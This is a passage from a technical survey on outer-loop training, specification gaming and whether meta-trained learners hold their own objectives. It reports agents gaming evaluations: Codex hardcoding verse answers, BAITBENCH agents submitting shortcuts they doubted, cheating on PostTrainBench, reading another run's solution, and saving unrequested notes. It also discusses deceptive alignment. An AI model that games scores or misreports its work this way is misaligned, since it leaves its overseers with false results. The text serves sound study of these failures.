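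The score causes problems when it rewards a shift that the designers don't want. The coffee program has an incentive to wake the sleeper. Training that corrects each prediction separately would normally keep this incentive hidden, in the sense introduced earlier, but an outer loop could reveal it.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments was population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced as a way to tune hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate. One common version works as follows:

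1. Train a population of networks in parallel, each with its own starting weights and hyperparameters.
2. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, score every network. The score need not be the loss that the inner loop lowers.
3. Replace each network in the worst fifth with a copy of one from the best fifth, including both its weights and its hyperparameters.
4. Randomly multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, then continue training.

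Krueger and colleagues describe a slightly different last step, in which every network's hyperparameters change, not just those of the copies.

PBT works well as a tuning method. With 40 agents learning to play a set of 3D games, it raised the average final score from 93% to 106% of human performance. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters. Copying only the weights helped somewhat, but copying both worked best. They note that when one agent is lucky in its exploration, PBT quickly spreads what that agent learned to the others.

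Because PBT copies weights, it can select behaviour directly, whereas an outer loop that sets only a learning rate can influence behaviour only through the training that follows. If a network happens to act in a way that makes its later data easier, PBT can copy that network across the population, even though no step of the inner loop rewarded that behaviour.

### A forecast that affects the next target

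Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a training method reveals an incentive of this kind. In the first, a learner receives no inputs and must forecast two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both average zero, so the best forecast for the current round is always (0, 0). The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it falls to zero for one round whenever the previous forecast for y₂ was above 0.5. (The paper's introduction has the two targets the other way round, but its formal definition and its plots agree on this version.)

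Suppose σ² = 1. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 1 on each target, or 2 per round. Forecasting just over 0.5 for y₂ raises the error on that target to 1.25, so the first round's total is 2.25. From the second round on, y₁ is exactly zero, so the total falls to 1.25. With earlier rounds held fixed, the distorted forecast is therefore worse in any single round, but it is much better over many rounds.

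Gradient descent doesn't account for the later benefit. Each update compares the forecast with the current target and, on average, moves the forecast back towards zero. Learners trained this way almost never kept the distorted forecast. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which tuned the learning rate and scored each learner by its loss on the last step of the interval. In large populations, the learners often ended up with forecasts above 0.5 for y₂.

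This probably happens because random targets keep moving the forecasts, so a few learners' forecasts go above 0.5 by chance. Those learners then have an easier first target and a lower loss, so PBT copies them. A low learning rate would also help preserve the distortion, because the inner loop would correct it more slowly.

### Playing against one's own past

In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

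| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, whatever the agent did before. If it cooperates with probability p in every round, its average reward is −(1 − p)/2, which is 0 if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects.

Krueger and colleagues count defection as the correct behaviour, although it earns less reward in the long run. A learner that values only immediate reward has no incentive to change its future data, so a designer might make a system short-sighted as a safeguard. The test checks whether that safeguard works. The inner loop was REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them, and it ignored all future reward. The agent could not observe its previous move, and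 its policy had a single parameter, which set p.

Agents trained without an outer loop almost always learned to defect, but those trained with PBT often learned to cooperate. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent, and with shorter intervals, which give PBT more opportunities to copy that agent. At short intervals, the average rate of cooperation came close to 1. Hubinger has written code to replicate parts of this experiment.

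The effect of short intervals is surprising because PBT scored each agent only on the last reward before the comparison, so with an interval of one round, its horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues explain the result with an example of five agents that have no inner loop and always cooperate, until agent 1 switches to defection. After every round, PBT copies the best agent over the worst. They describe the first two rounds, and the table continues the example until it settles.

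| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copy made afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 over 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
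| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No change |

An agent that switches to defecting does well for one round because it plays against its own earlier cooperation. After that it plays against its own defection and falls behind. PBT can favour cooperators without looking ahead, because an agent's current policy is a good predictor of its previous move, which set the conditions it now faces.

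A longer horizon can have the same effect without this correlation. To show this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that applied REINFORCE to the total reward over T rounds. If an agent raises p by a small amount δ for T rounds, it loses δ/2 in each of them and gains δ in all but the first, so its total reward changes by

$$(T-1)\,\delta-\tfrac12 T\delta=\Big(\tfrac{T}{2}-1\Big)\delta.$$

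This is negative for one round, zero for two and positive for anything longer. In the experiments, agents learned to cooperate only when the outer loop counted more than one round (T > 1). At T = 1, the outer loop made them learn to defect faster than they did without it.

### A failure without an outer loop

Correlation alone can also mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the agent averaged only immediate rewards and chose a random action 10% of the time. If it had cooperated on the previous move half the time, regardless of its current action, it would have estimated a reward of 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would have defected.

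But the agent tends to repeat its last action, so its rewards for each action come mostly from rounds that followed the same action. The average for each action therefore includes the effects of the previous one. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent went on cooperating most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. By the formula for average reward, this value corresponds to cooperating in about 86% of rounds. In the other runs it learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

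Much longer runs (50,000 steps) still showed failures, but only when the researchers gave the agent one false memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this artificial start, the agent always learned to defect.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners of this general type in related problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. They prove that such a learner can converge to a policy only if every action the policy chooses is the best one, given that policy. Permanent cooperation fails this condition, since an agent that always cooperated would gain by defecting once. The agents here seem to have kept switching between two actions with nearly equal estimates instead of converging, which the result doesn't rule out.

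### Swapping the environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which the 2019 version called environment swapping. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move each learner to the next copy at every step, so learner i acts in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's score comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison.

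Each learner now takes over the copy that another has just left, so the benefit of cooperating goes to a rival. This reverses the result of the five-agent example. While the population contains both types, some defector usually follows a cooperator and earns 1/2, the highest possible reward, and some cooperator usually follows a defector and earns −1, the lowest. PBT then copies the defector over the cooperator. If the example starts again with agent 1's switch to defection and the same first copy, all five agents defect from round 7 onwards.

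In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without an outer loop. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning passed every run that used swapping.

Swapping breaks the link between a learner's earlier actions and the conditions under which the outer loop scores it. It doesn't penalize cooperation or change any payoffs. It works only as long as the copies don't affect one another.

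### The simulated news site

In the third experiment, which was closer to a real application, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interests them. Their interest in its topic also grows.

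The inner loop trained the recommender, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict clicks. Every ten steps, PBT compared 20 recommenders by accuracy and copied only weights; it did not tune hyperparameters. The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The audience and its interests both changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

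The simulation's rules guarantee some shift whatever the recommender does, so only the additional shift is evidence about PBT. Even that might be a side effect of better recommendations, because showing people articles they like makes them more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, those trained with PBT caused less shift than the others, and above 60% they caused more.

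This comparison only partly separates the two effects, because accuracy also rises when the audience becomes more predictable. The results also held only when the initial audience was fairly evenly mixed and its membership changed faster than its interests. The experiment shows that an outer loop can increase these shifts, but the unit tests are better evidence of why it does.

Context swapping made little difference to the shift under population-based training (PBT), and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The recommenders moved between 20 copies of the environment every ten steps, which was often enough. Krueger and colleagues attribute context swapping's failure to the copies becoming too different from one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies can differ only in the previous move, and the payoffs are always the same. On the simulated news site, each audience develops its own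 interests, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

Swapping can remove a learner's advantage over its rivals, but it can't prevent a shift that every recommender causes. Maharaj concludes that some situations need other remedies, such as objectives that explicitly account for these shifts.

### Retraining as an outer loop

Companies can create a similar effect without PBT. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a recommender that estimates a long-term result, such as session length, for each item it could show. It shows the item with the highest estimate, without planning any later recommendations. The company then retrains the estimates on data from the sessions that followed.

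Repeating this cycle amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Retraining estimates how well the current policy works over the longer period, and choosing the items with the highest new estimates improves on that policy. Under simple conditions, the cycle eventually reaches the policy that a far-sighted learner would find. In practice, good estimates are hard to get and audiences also change for other reasons, so a real recommender may never reach that policy. The paper suggests treating the system's effective horizon as the longest one in the metrics it optimizes.

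Language models raise the same issue when they learn from their own output. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that training on fixed text can't reward a model for influencing that text, because the text doesn't depend on what the model does. This no longer holds once developers train on AI-generated text.

### Whose objective the behaviour follows

In the unit tests, the inner loss rewarded only short-term results, with or without an outer loop, and favoured honest forecasts and defection. Yet adding an outer loop often produced distorted forecasts and cooperation, which a designer who looked only at the inner loss would not have predicted.

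The distorted forecast is a clear case of fault (a), because it does lower the average loss when σ² is large enough, and a more accurate outer loop would favour it more strongly. The prisoner's dilemma with an interval of one round is harder to classify. It is fault (b) if the score is meant to measure what an action earns in the current round, because PBT misestimates this by comparing agents whose previous moves were different. Q-learning makes a similar mistake. If the score is meant to measure what a policy earns in regular use, PBT ranks the agents correctly, but the designers wanted something else.

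Neither reading requires the learner to have an internal objective, since its whole policy is one number. If the researchers stopped all training and changed the payoffs so that cooperation never helped, a cooperating agent would go on cooperating at the same rate. If PBT kept running, the population could adapt, because PBT responds to the rewards. The selection process, rather than any foresight in the agent, therefore explains why a cooperating agent can appear to give up reward now to get more later.

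This supports the incentive view more than the inner-objective view, since it shows that far-sighted behaviour is poor evidence of a far-sighted goal. It also weakens one possible safeguard against such goals, training only on immediate reward, because an outer loop can still reward behaviour whose benefits come later. Hubinger and colleagues list an objective that extends beyond the next change to the system's weights as one of their conditions for deceptive alignment.

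*Scheming AIs* (2023) uses Krueger and colleagues' results to make this argument about more capable systems. In its example, a thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, with ordinary training along the way, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the final game. Agents that used the earlier games to prepare for the last one would have an advantage. A capable agent might gain that advantage by planning for the final game, or it might have learned a habit, such as trying risky strategies early on, that happens to make it better by the end. The selection step would not distinguish between the two, because it measures only the result.

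## Language-model agents as the outer loop

The outer loops described so far searched with gradients, random changes or rules for copying the best candidate. Since 2025, engineers have often used a language model instead, which edits training code, runs it and keeps whatever scores better. A language model can read its instructions, the evaluation script and the error messages, so it may find ways to raise the score that a blind search would almost never find. The language model might then be gaming the specification even though the learner it designs is ordinary.

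### One cycle of autoresearch

Autoresearch, an open-source project that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, reduces the idea to one training file of about 630 lines. The file holds a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop, and the agent may change any of it. A separate script, which the agent may not change, loads the data and measures the result. One cycle works as follows:

1. The agent reads the code and the earlier results, then picks a change, such as a different batch size.
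2. It edits the training file and saves the new version.
3. The file trains a model for 300 seconds on one GPU.
4. The measuring script reports the loss on validation text in bits per byte, where lower is better.
5. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

Here θ is the whole training file, and the meta-objective is a single validation loss. Each run is limited to 300 seconds rather than a set number of steps, so faster code counts as an improvement. The search also finds training recipes for runs of this length, and those recipes may not suit longer runs.

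This simple method works surprisingly well. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agent designs on 18 research tasks, with the same language model and 100 experiments per run. Autoresearch improved held-out test scores by an average of 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the metric's full range. The best design, a much more complicated tree search, improved them by 0.193.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the loop works because its score is "scalar and unambiguous". The score is a single number, but it can improve by luck or because an edit made the test easier.

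### An easier test for a recommender

In *RecEvolve*, Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) let a team of agents redesign a recommendation model in use at Google. In one session, the agents cut the batch size from about 8,000 to 1,000, and the scores rose. The model had to pick out the right item from the others in its batch, so a smaller batch gave it fewer wrong items to choose from. Suppose a model ranks the right item above 99% of the others. The right item comes about 81st among 8,000 items but about 11th among 1,000, which is inside the top 50 that the main metric counts, so the score can rise even though the model has not improved. A person noticed the problem and restored the earlier version.

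When the agents had only short training runs, they chose learning rates as high as 3.0, a case of short-horizon bias pushing the learning rate up. Pan and colleagues compared short runs with full runs of 2 million steps.

Both are examples of fault (a), because the changes raised the score as written. Neither needed a language model, since a random search over batch sizes and learning rates would have kept the same changes.

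The main search produced real gains. It completed 41 runs in about two days, and the winning model raised the main ranking metric from 0.4796 to 0.5751. The model also raised a measure of user satisfaction by 3.77% in a live test, which is much better evidence than the ranking metric because changing the batch size can't make a live test easier.

### Hardcoded answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that a blind search would have been very unlikely to find. Two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were asked to write a program for an app that checks Quran recitation. The program had to identify the verses in an automatic transcript, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that weren't recitation. Its score was the sum of three error rates over 258 recordings, and an empty program scored 2. Each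 agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour.

Both agents arrived at the same general method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when Codex was only modestly ahead. Codex then wrote special cases for many of its remaining errors. One of its programs contained a table entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. The scoring script made this easy by printing the correct verse numbers after every mistake. Two of the Codex programs even scored lower than the correct labels, which scored about 0.008 because two recordings were labeled inconsistently.

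In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 recordings, told the agents about them, removed the correct answers from the error reports, and isolated each run from the others. The hardcoding disappeared. Errors in the table are averages unless noted otherwise.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, all recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study, hardcoded verse numbers in each run | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |
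| Second study, training recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, held-out, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex came second on the full held-out score because one of its programs accepted a recording that wasn't recitation. Only two held-out recordings tested for this mistake, so making it once worsened that program's score by 0.5. On the rest of the task, Codex's programs were better and more consistent. Its extra tuning neither helped nor hurt performance on new recordings. The best program had a held-out error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built system it replaced.

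The first study is the clearest evidence that specification gaming depends on the searcher as well as the incentive. Both agents were scored the same way and had the same instructions, opportunity and incentive to use the loophole, but only Codex used it. Claude Code's early stopping doesn't fully explain the difference, because it explicitly declined to add special cases in its runs. However, the study covered one task with three runs per agent, and the instructions didn't prohibit memorizing answers.

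### Shortcuts that the agents described

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) tested the searcher more directly by planting shortcuts in three prediction tasks. In one task, the data came from many sources, such as users or devices. About 40% of the variation in the target came from measured features, 40% from a fixed offset for each source, and 20% from noise. The public test used the same sources as the training data, so averaging a source's four training values could explain about 75% of the variation. A hidden test used new sources, so only the 40% from measured features was predictable.

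Across seven agents, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of the reduction came from one agent, GPT-5.4.

The 60.2% under the basic instructions is harder to interpret than the 54.0% under the explicit rule. The basic instructions asked for the lowest error and didn't mention new sources. If sources recur, averaging their past values is ordinary statistics, so some of these runs look more like meta-overfitting than cheating. The explicit rule prohibited keeping a solution that depended on overlapping sources or duplicated data, but more than half of the runs under it broke the rule or still failed in the way it described.

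Unlike an evolutionary search, the agents also left write-ups of their work. In 681 runs that both judges classified as hacking, the agents identified the shortcut or questioned the method 59.3% of the time. In 16.6% of these runs, they explicitly questioned the method's validity but submitted it anyway. The explicit rule often changed how agents described a solution without changing the solution itself. In cases where they hacked both with and without the rule, the rate of explicit doubts rose from 9.7% to 26.5% when the rule was added.

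Prasad and colleagues also ran the original autoresearch with five agents and saw no cheating, even after they added pressure to get good results. They then tested PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune a language model for a given test. With the rules against specific cheats removed, agents cheated in four of five runs. Prasad and colleagues suspected that autoresearch's requirement to log every experiment helped to prevent cheating. In a small trial on PostTrainBench, adding that requirement reduced cheating from two runs in three to none. But all the main BAITBENCH runs also required such a log, so logging is not enough to prevent cheating.

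Some searches of this kind produce programs that follow fixed rules and don't learn, such as the Quran programs and programs for cloud scheduling. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) includes a cloud-scheduling problem, Can't Be Late, among its five test problems. The program must finish a computing job by a deadline on cheap machines that the provider can withdraw. Some of the cloud-scheduling programs that language models found used the evaluator as an oracle, taking from it information that a real scheduler wouldn't have. A scheduling program doesn't train, so its behaviour can't reflect a learned goal.

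The gaming therefore depends partly on the searcher, but it still succeeds only because the score is flawed. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the evaluator as the part of the research system most exposed to gaming. The evaluator fully explains RecEvolve's batch-size failure, but it doesn't explain why only one of the two agents hardcoded verses.

### The best of many noisy runs

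A search can also mislead its designers without any exploit, through fault (b). Suppose 1,000 recipes are equally good, but the measured accuracy of each varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the 1,000 scores will be about 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the winner will look about 1.6 points better than it is.

A loop that keeps every new best score will also record steady progress. If no edit has any effect, the chance that the k-th edit beats the starting recipe and all earlier edits is 1/(k + 1). The last column of the table is the sum of these chances.

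| Edits tried | Winner's false lead, one run each | Winner's false lead, ten runs each | Useless edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 6 or 7 |

Most of those edits come early, so the record resembles a real search that improves quickly and then slows down.

In practice, some candidates are better than others. If their true quality has standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation σ, both following a bell curve, then on average

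$$\text{true lead}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{measured lead}.$$

With s = σ = 0.5, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 2.3 points above average, but only half of that is real.

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents submitted 1,197 trials on three training tasks and kept 45. On the largest task, they kept 36 of 900, whereas noise alone would produce about six. On the other two, they kept 5 of 200 and 4 of 97, about what noise would produce, so evidence of real improvement on those tasks has to come from the size and cause of the gains.

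In the 200-trial search, an agent found a faster way to run part of the model, and later trials used the saved time to train on more text. The benchmark score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244. The 97-trial search cut the training time of an image classifier from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds. Ning and colleagues used code that the agents could not edit to measure that time over ten seeds, and rejected recipes with less than 96% accuracy.

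Noise may also explain some failures that researchers had blamed on overfitting. Earlier work had found that research agents' results could get worse as the search continued. *AIRA_2* (2026) reproduced this decline when agents scored their own work, then eliminated it by scoring every candidate with the same hidden evaluation. Choosing the winner on data the search had already used worked almost as well as choosing it on fresh data, which suggests that the decline came more from lucky data splits than from memorized data.

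### How often tuning goes too far

Ordinary searches over settings such as the learning rate have the same problem. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call it overtuning and define it as

$$\text{overtuning}_t=\text{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{s\le t}\text{test}(\lambda_s^*),$$

where λ*_s is the setting with the best validation score after s trials, and test(·) is its error on new data. For example, a search might start with a test error of 10%, reach 6% with a later leader, and finish at 8%. It has overtuned by 2 points and lost half of its 4-point gain. A gap between validation and test scores doesn't establish overtuning, because the search may still have chosen the best setting.

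Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. But in about 10%, the final setting was worse than the first one tried. These percentages exclude runs in which tuning hardly improved the test result at any point. The share of runs with overtuning ranged from almost none in one study to more than half in two others.

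More reliable scores reduced overtuning. In one set of 14,400 runs, the odds of overtuning were about 38% lower when the search averaged over 25 splits of the data instead of using one, and about 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500. Longer searches overtuned more often, although the effect levelled off. Stopping early helped only slightly, perhaps because it can also prevent the search from finding better settings.

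### Held-out tests and repeated runs

Averaging over ten seeds cuts the winner's false lead from 1.6 points to 0.5 in the example above, but it requires ten times the computation. Searching with single runs and then retraining the winner with new seeds takes less. The new average is a fair estimate of the winner's quality, though a better candidate may have lost the search through bad luck. Neither method would expose a smaller batch that makes the test easier, because it does so with every seed.

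Held-out tests can detect memorized answers if the search doesn't use them too often. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, built a system that adopts a candidate only if its gain also appears on held-out data. This blocks many false improvements, but every decision uses the held-out score, which gradually becomes part of what the search optimizes. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (October 2026) avoids this by running its final tests only after the last round. Its agents choose training data for a language model and see the model's full results on a set of practice benchmarks.

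The held-out test must also change whatever the shortcut depends on. New recordings exposed memorized verses, but new data with the same small batch would not have exposed RecEvolve's shortcut. In BAITBENCH's task with many sources, the shortcut would also have scored well on a hidden test that used the same sources.

A test is also useless if the agent can access it. During the Quran study, a Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Claude Code twice saved unrequested notes for "future runs". Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected runs from the second study and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project, without the history or the test data.

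### A second agent as a screen

When a search builds new candidates from old ones, an exploit can pass from parents to their descendants. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that candidates grew more alike as a search continued, and that early scores helped predict the final result. An exploit in an early parent could therefore do lasting damage to the search, which is a good reason to check candidates before using them as parents.

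In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested such a screen in Vesper, a system that writes programs to pack 26 circles into a square. The score is the sum of the radii, and the best human result is 2.634. Without a screen, the stronger of two language models produced programs with scores above 10 billion. The screen was a separate agent that read each program and rejected those that exploited the scoring function. It rejected 7.8% of the stronger model's programs, or 16.6% when the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts, and none of the weaker model's programs.

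The weaker model was also the screener, so it might have missed some exploits. But none of its unscreened searches returned an impossible score, which suggests that it produced few or no exploits.

It is less clear that the screen improved the search, and each setting had only two runs. After the unscreened searches, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3. The stronger model's best remaining packing scored 2.63599, which matched one screened result and beat the other (2.63110). A simple limit on plausible scores worked as well here, though few problems have such an obvious limit. With the weaker model, the screen used part of the budget and the results were slightly worse.

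Ishibashi and colleagues report how often the screener rejected programs, but not how often it was wrong. Even a low error rate could matter, because the exploits that get through are likely to have the highest scores. Suppose a search produces 26 exploits, the average number that the screener rejected in one setting. If the screener has a 95% chance of catching each exploit, independently of the others, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets through. If it has a 99% chance of catching each, that falls to 23%.

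BAITBENCH comes closest to measuring how often judges err. Its two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but both could be wrong when they agree. On 25 cases with clear human labels, each judge matched the human label 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases and matched the human label in 18 of them. Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so accuracy on typical runs is probably higher.

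Those judges also had more information than Vesper's screener, including the hidden-test scores and a record of what each agent had done. In BAITBENCH's third task, the labels were coin flips, so agents could score well only by fitting the public test. Both judges found hacking in 41 of these runs, and the evidence in every one came from the record of the run, not from the submitted code, so a screener that reads only the code would probably have passed them.

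## Whether a meta-trained learner has an objective of its own

None of the learners described so far needed a goal of its own to go wrong. Better candidates for an inner objective are meta-trained reinforcement learners, which adapt to each new task through their memory while their weights stay frozen. To show that such a system pursues an objective nobody intended, researchers would want it to pass three tests:

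1. Competence: it still acts skilfully in conditions unlike those of its training.
2. Consistency: its mistakes there all aim at one identifiable alternative to the intended goal.
3. Intervention: changing some internal quantity redirects its behaviour in the way that alternative predicts.

The competence test rules out ordinary poor transfer, because networks that memorized their training tasks fail it, as do learned optimizers that diverge when run for more steps than in training.

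In the consistency test, a wrong belief can look like a wrong goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent in a grid world may miss its target while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. The researchers therefore decoded a map of the grid from a language model's internal activity and judged the model's moves against that map.

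Behaviour alone can't replace the intervention test. Hubinger and colleagues describe how training selects a mesa-optimizer roughly as

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi;\theta)\big],$$

where π_θ is the policy, meaning the system's way of choosing actions. The base objective depends on the weights only through the policy, so two inner objectives that lead to the same policy get the same score. An observer who sees only the actions can't separate them either, and can't rule out stored responses, since a long enough list of rules could always produce the same actions.

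*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that an agent's goals may emerge from its interaction with its surroundings rather than being internal properties. This is a fair objection to defining a goal by the intervention test. But fault (d) is a claim about what is inside the learner, so it needs evidence from inside the learner.

### Slot machines and frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network with 48 memory units on pairs of slot machines. For each episode they cleared the network's memory and drew each machine's chance of paying out uniformly between 0 and 1. The network then made 100 pulls. Before each pull it received its last action, the resulting reward and the number of the pull. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights over 20,000 episodes to raise the total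 reward. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs.

To do well, the network has to try a machine that looks worse now and then. Suppose long experience puts the first machine's chance at 0.55, and the second, still untried, has an expected chance of 0.5. With one pull left, the first machine is better. With two left, staying on it earns 1.1 on average. Trying the second machine first earns slightly more, because the agent can keep it after a win, when its expected chance rises to 2/3, and go back after a loss:

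$$0.5+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23+0.55\right)\approx 1.108.$$

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learner needs to explore when its objective is total reward over a long enough period, so exploration doesn't have to be written into the objective.

Wang and colleagues measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always using the better machine. With its weights frozen, the network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, but higher regret than Gittins indices, which give the optimal strategy for this problem. These results average the best five of 100 training settings, chosen on separate episodes, so a typical run probably did worse. The network performed at chance when the researchers removed the reward from its inputs.

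In a second experiment, the network had 11 machines and five pulls. One of the first ten machines gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the amount revealed which machine gave 5. Pulling the eleventh first earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the others in turn. The trained network pulled the eleventh once and then stayed with the best machine. Because the informative machine was always the eleventh, this behavior could come from giving up immediate reward for information or from a fixed habit of pulling that machine first.

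Wang and colleagues also used a task that neuroscientists use to distinguish habit from planning. The learner chooses between two options, each of which leads to its own room three-quarters of the time and to the other option's room the rest of the time. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. If a choice leads to its less likely room and a reward follows, a habit learner repeats the choice, while a planner switches to the option that usually leads to that room. The network behaved like a planner, although the algorithm that trained it did no planning. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern has other interpretations. For example, the task had only two versions, so the network could have identified the current version and applied a stored response.

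*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used the same idea with 5 to 50 machines. The table gives the average total reward for some of the paper's settings.

| Machines | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins indices | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can score slightly higher than the Gittins method because Duan and colleagues had to approximate the Gittins indices, which are also designed for an endless run. To find out why RL² fell behind in the hardest setting, they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it matched that method's score. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but the outer loop hadn't found it. This is a failure of the search, and it gives no evidence that the network had a different objective.

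Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of machines whose chances of paying always added up to 1, so a loss on one machine was evidence in favour of the other. When tested on independent machines, these networks did worse than networks trained on independent ones. An ideal reasoner might make a similar mistake if it believed that one of two machines pays 75% of the time and the other 25%. If it starts on a machine that actually pays 70% of the time, it has about a 57% chance of never trying the other, even if the other pays 90%. Its errors follow a clear pattern, but it is still pursuing reward, with a false belief about the machines.

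Both teams' networks are competent at new tasks, and some of that competence extends beyond the training distribution. Neither team found an objective other than the reward it had trained for. Their evidence that the networks learned an algorithm comes mostly from the networks' behaviour.

### Beliefs inside the memory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues looked inside networks of this kind in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They used ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, all simple enough that the optimal solutions are known. On a pair of slot machines like Wang's, an optimal agent needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents on all 14 tasks.

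To compare the agents' internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues trained a small translator network to convert one agent's memory state into the other's. If the translated states follow the same course and lead to the same outputs, one agent can simulate the other. The optimal agents simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the optimal agents accurately, probably because the networks kept unnecessary detail. For example, an optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since both contain two heads and one tail, but a network may be in two different states. A translator can map both of the network's states to the optimal predictor's single state, but it cannot recover the network's state from that single state.

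On the slot machine tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, so a translator can recover the counts from it. Recovering a quantity from a network is therefore weak evidence that training put it there, and the matching outputs matter more.

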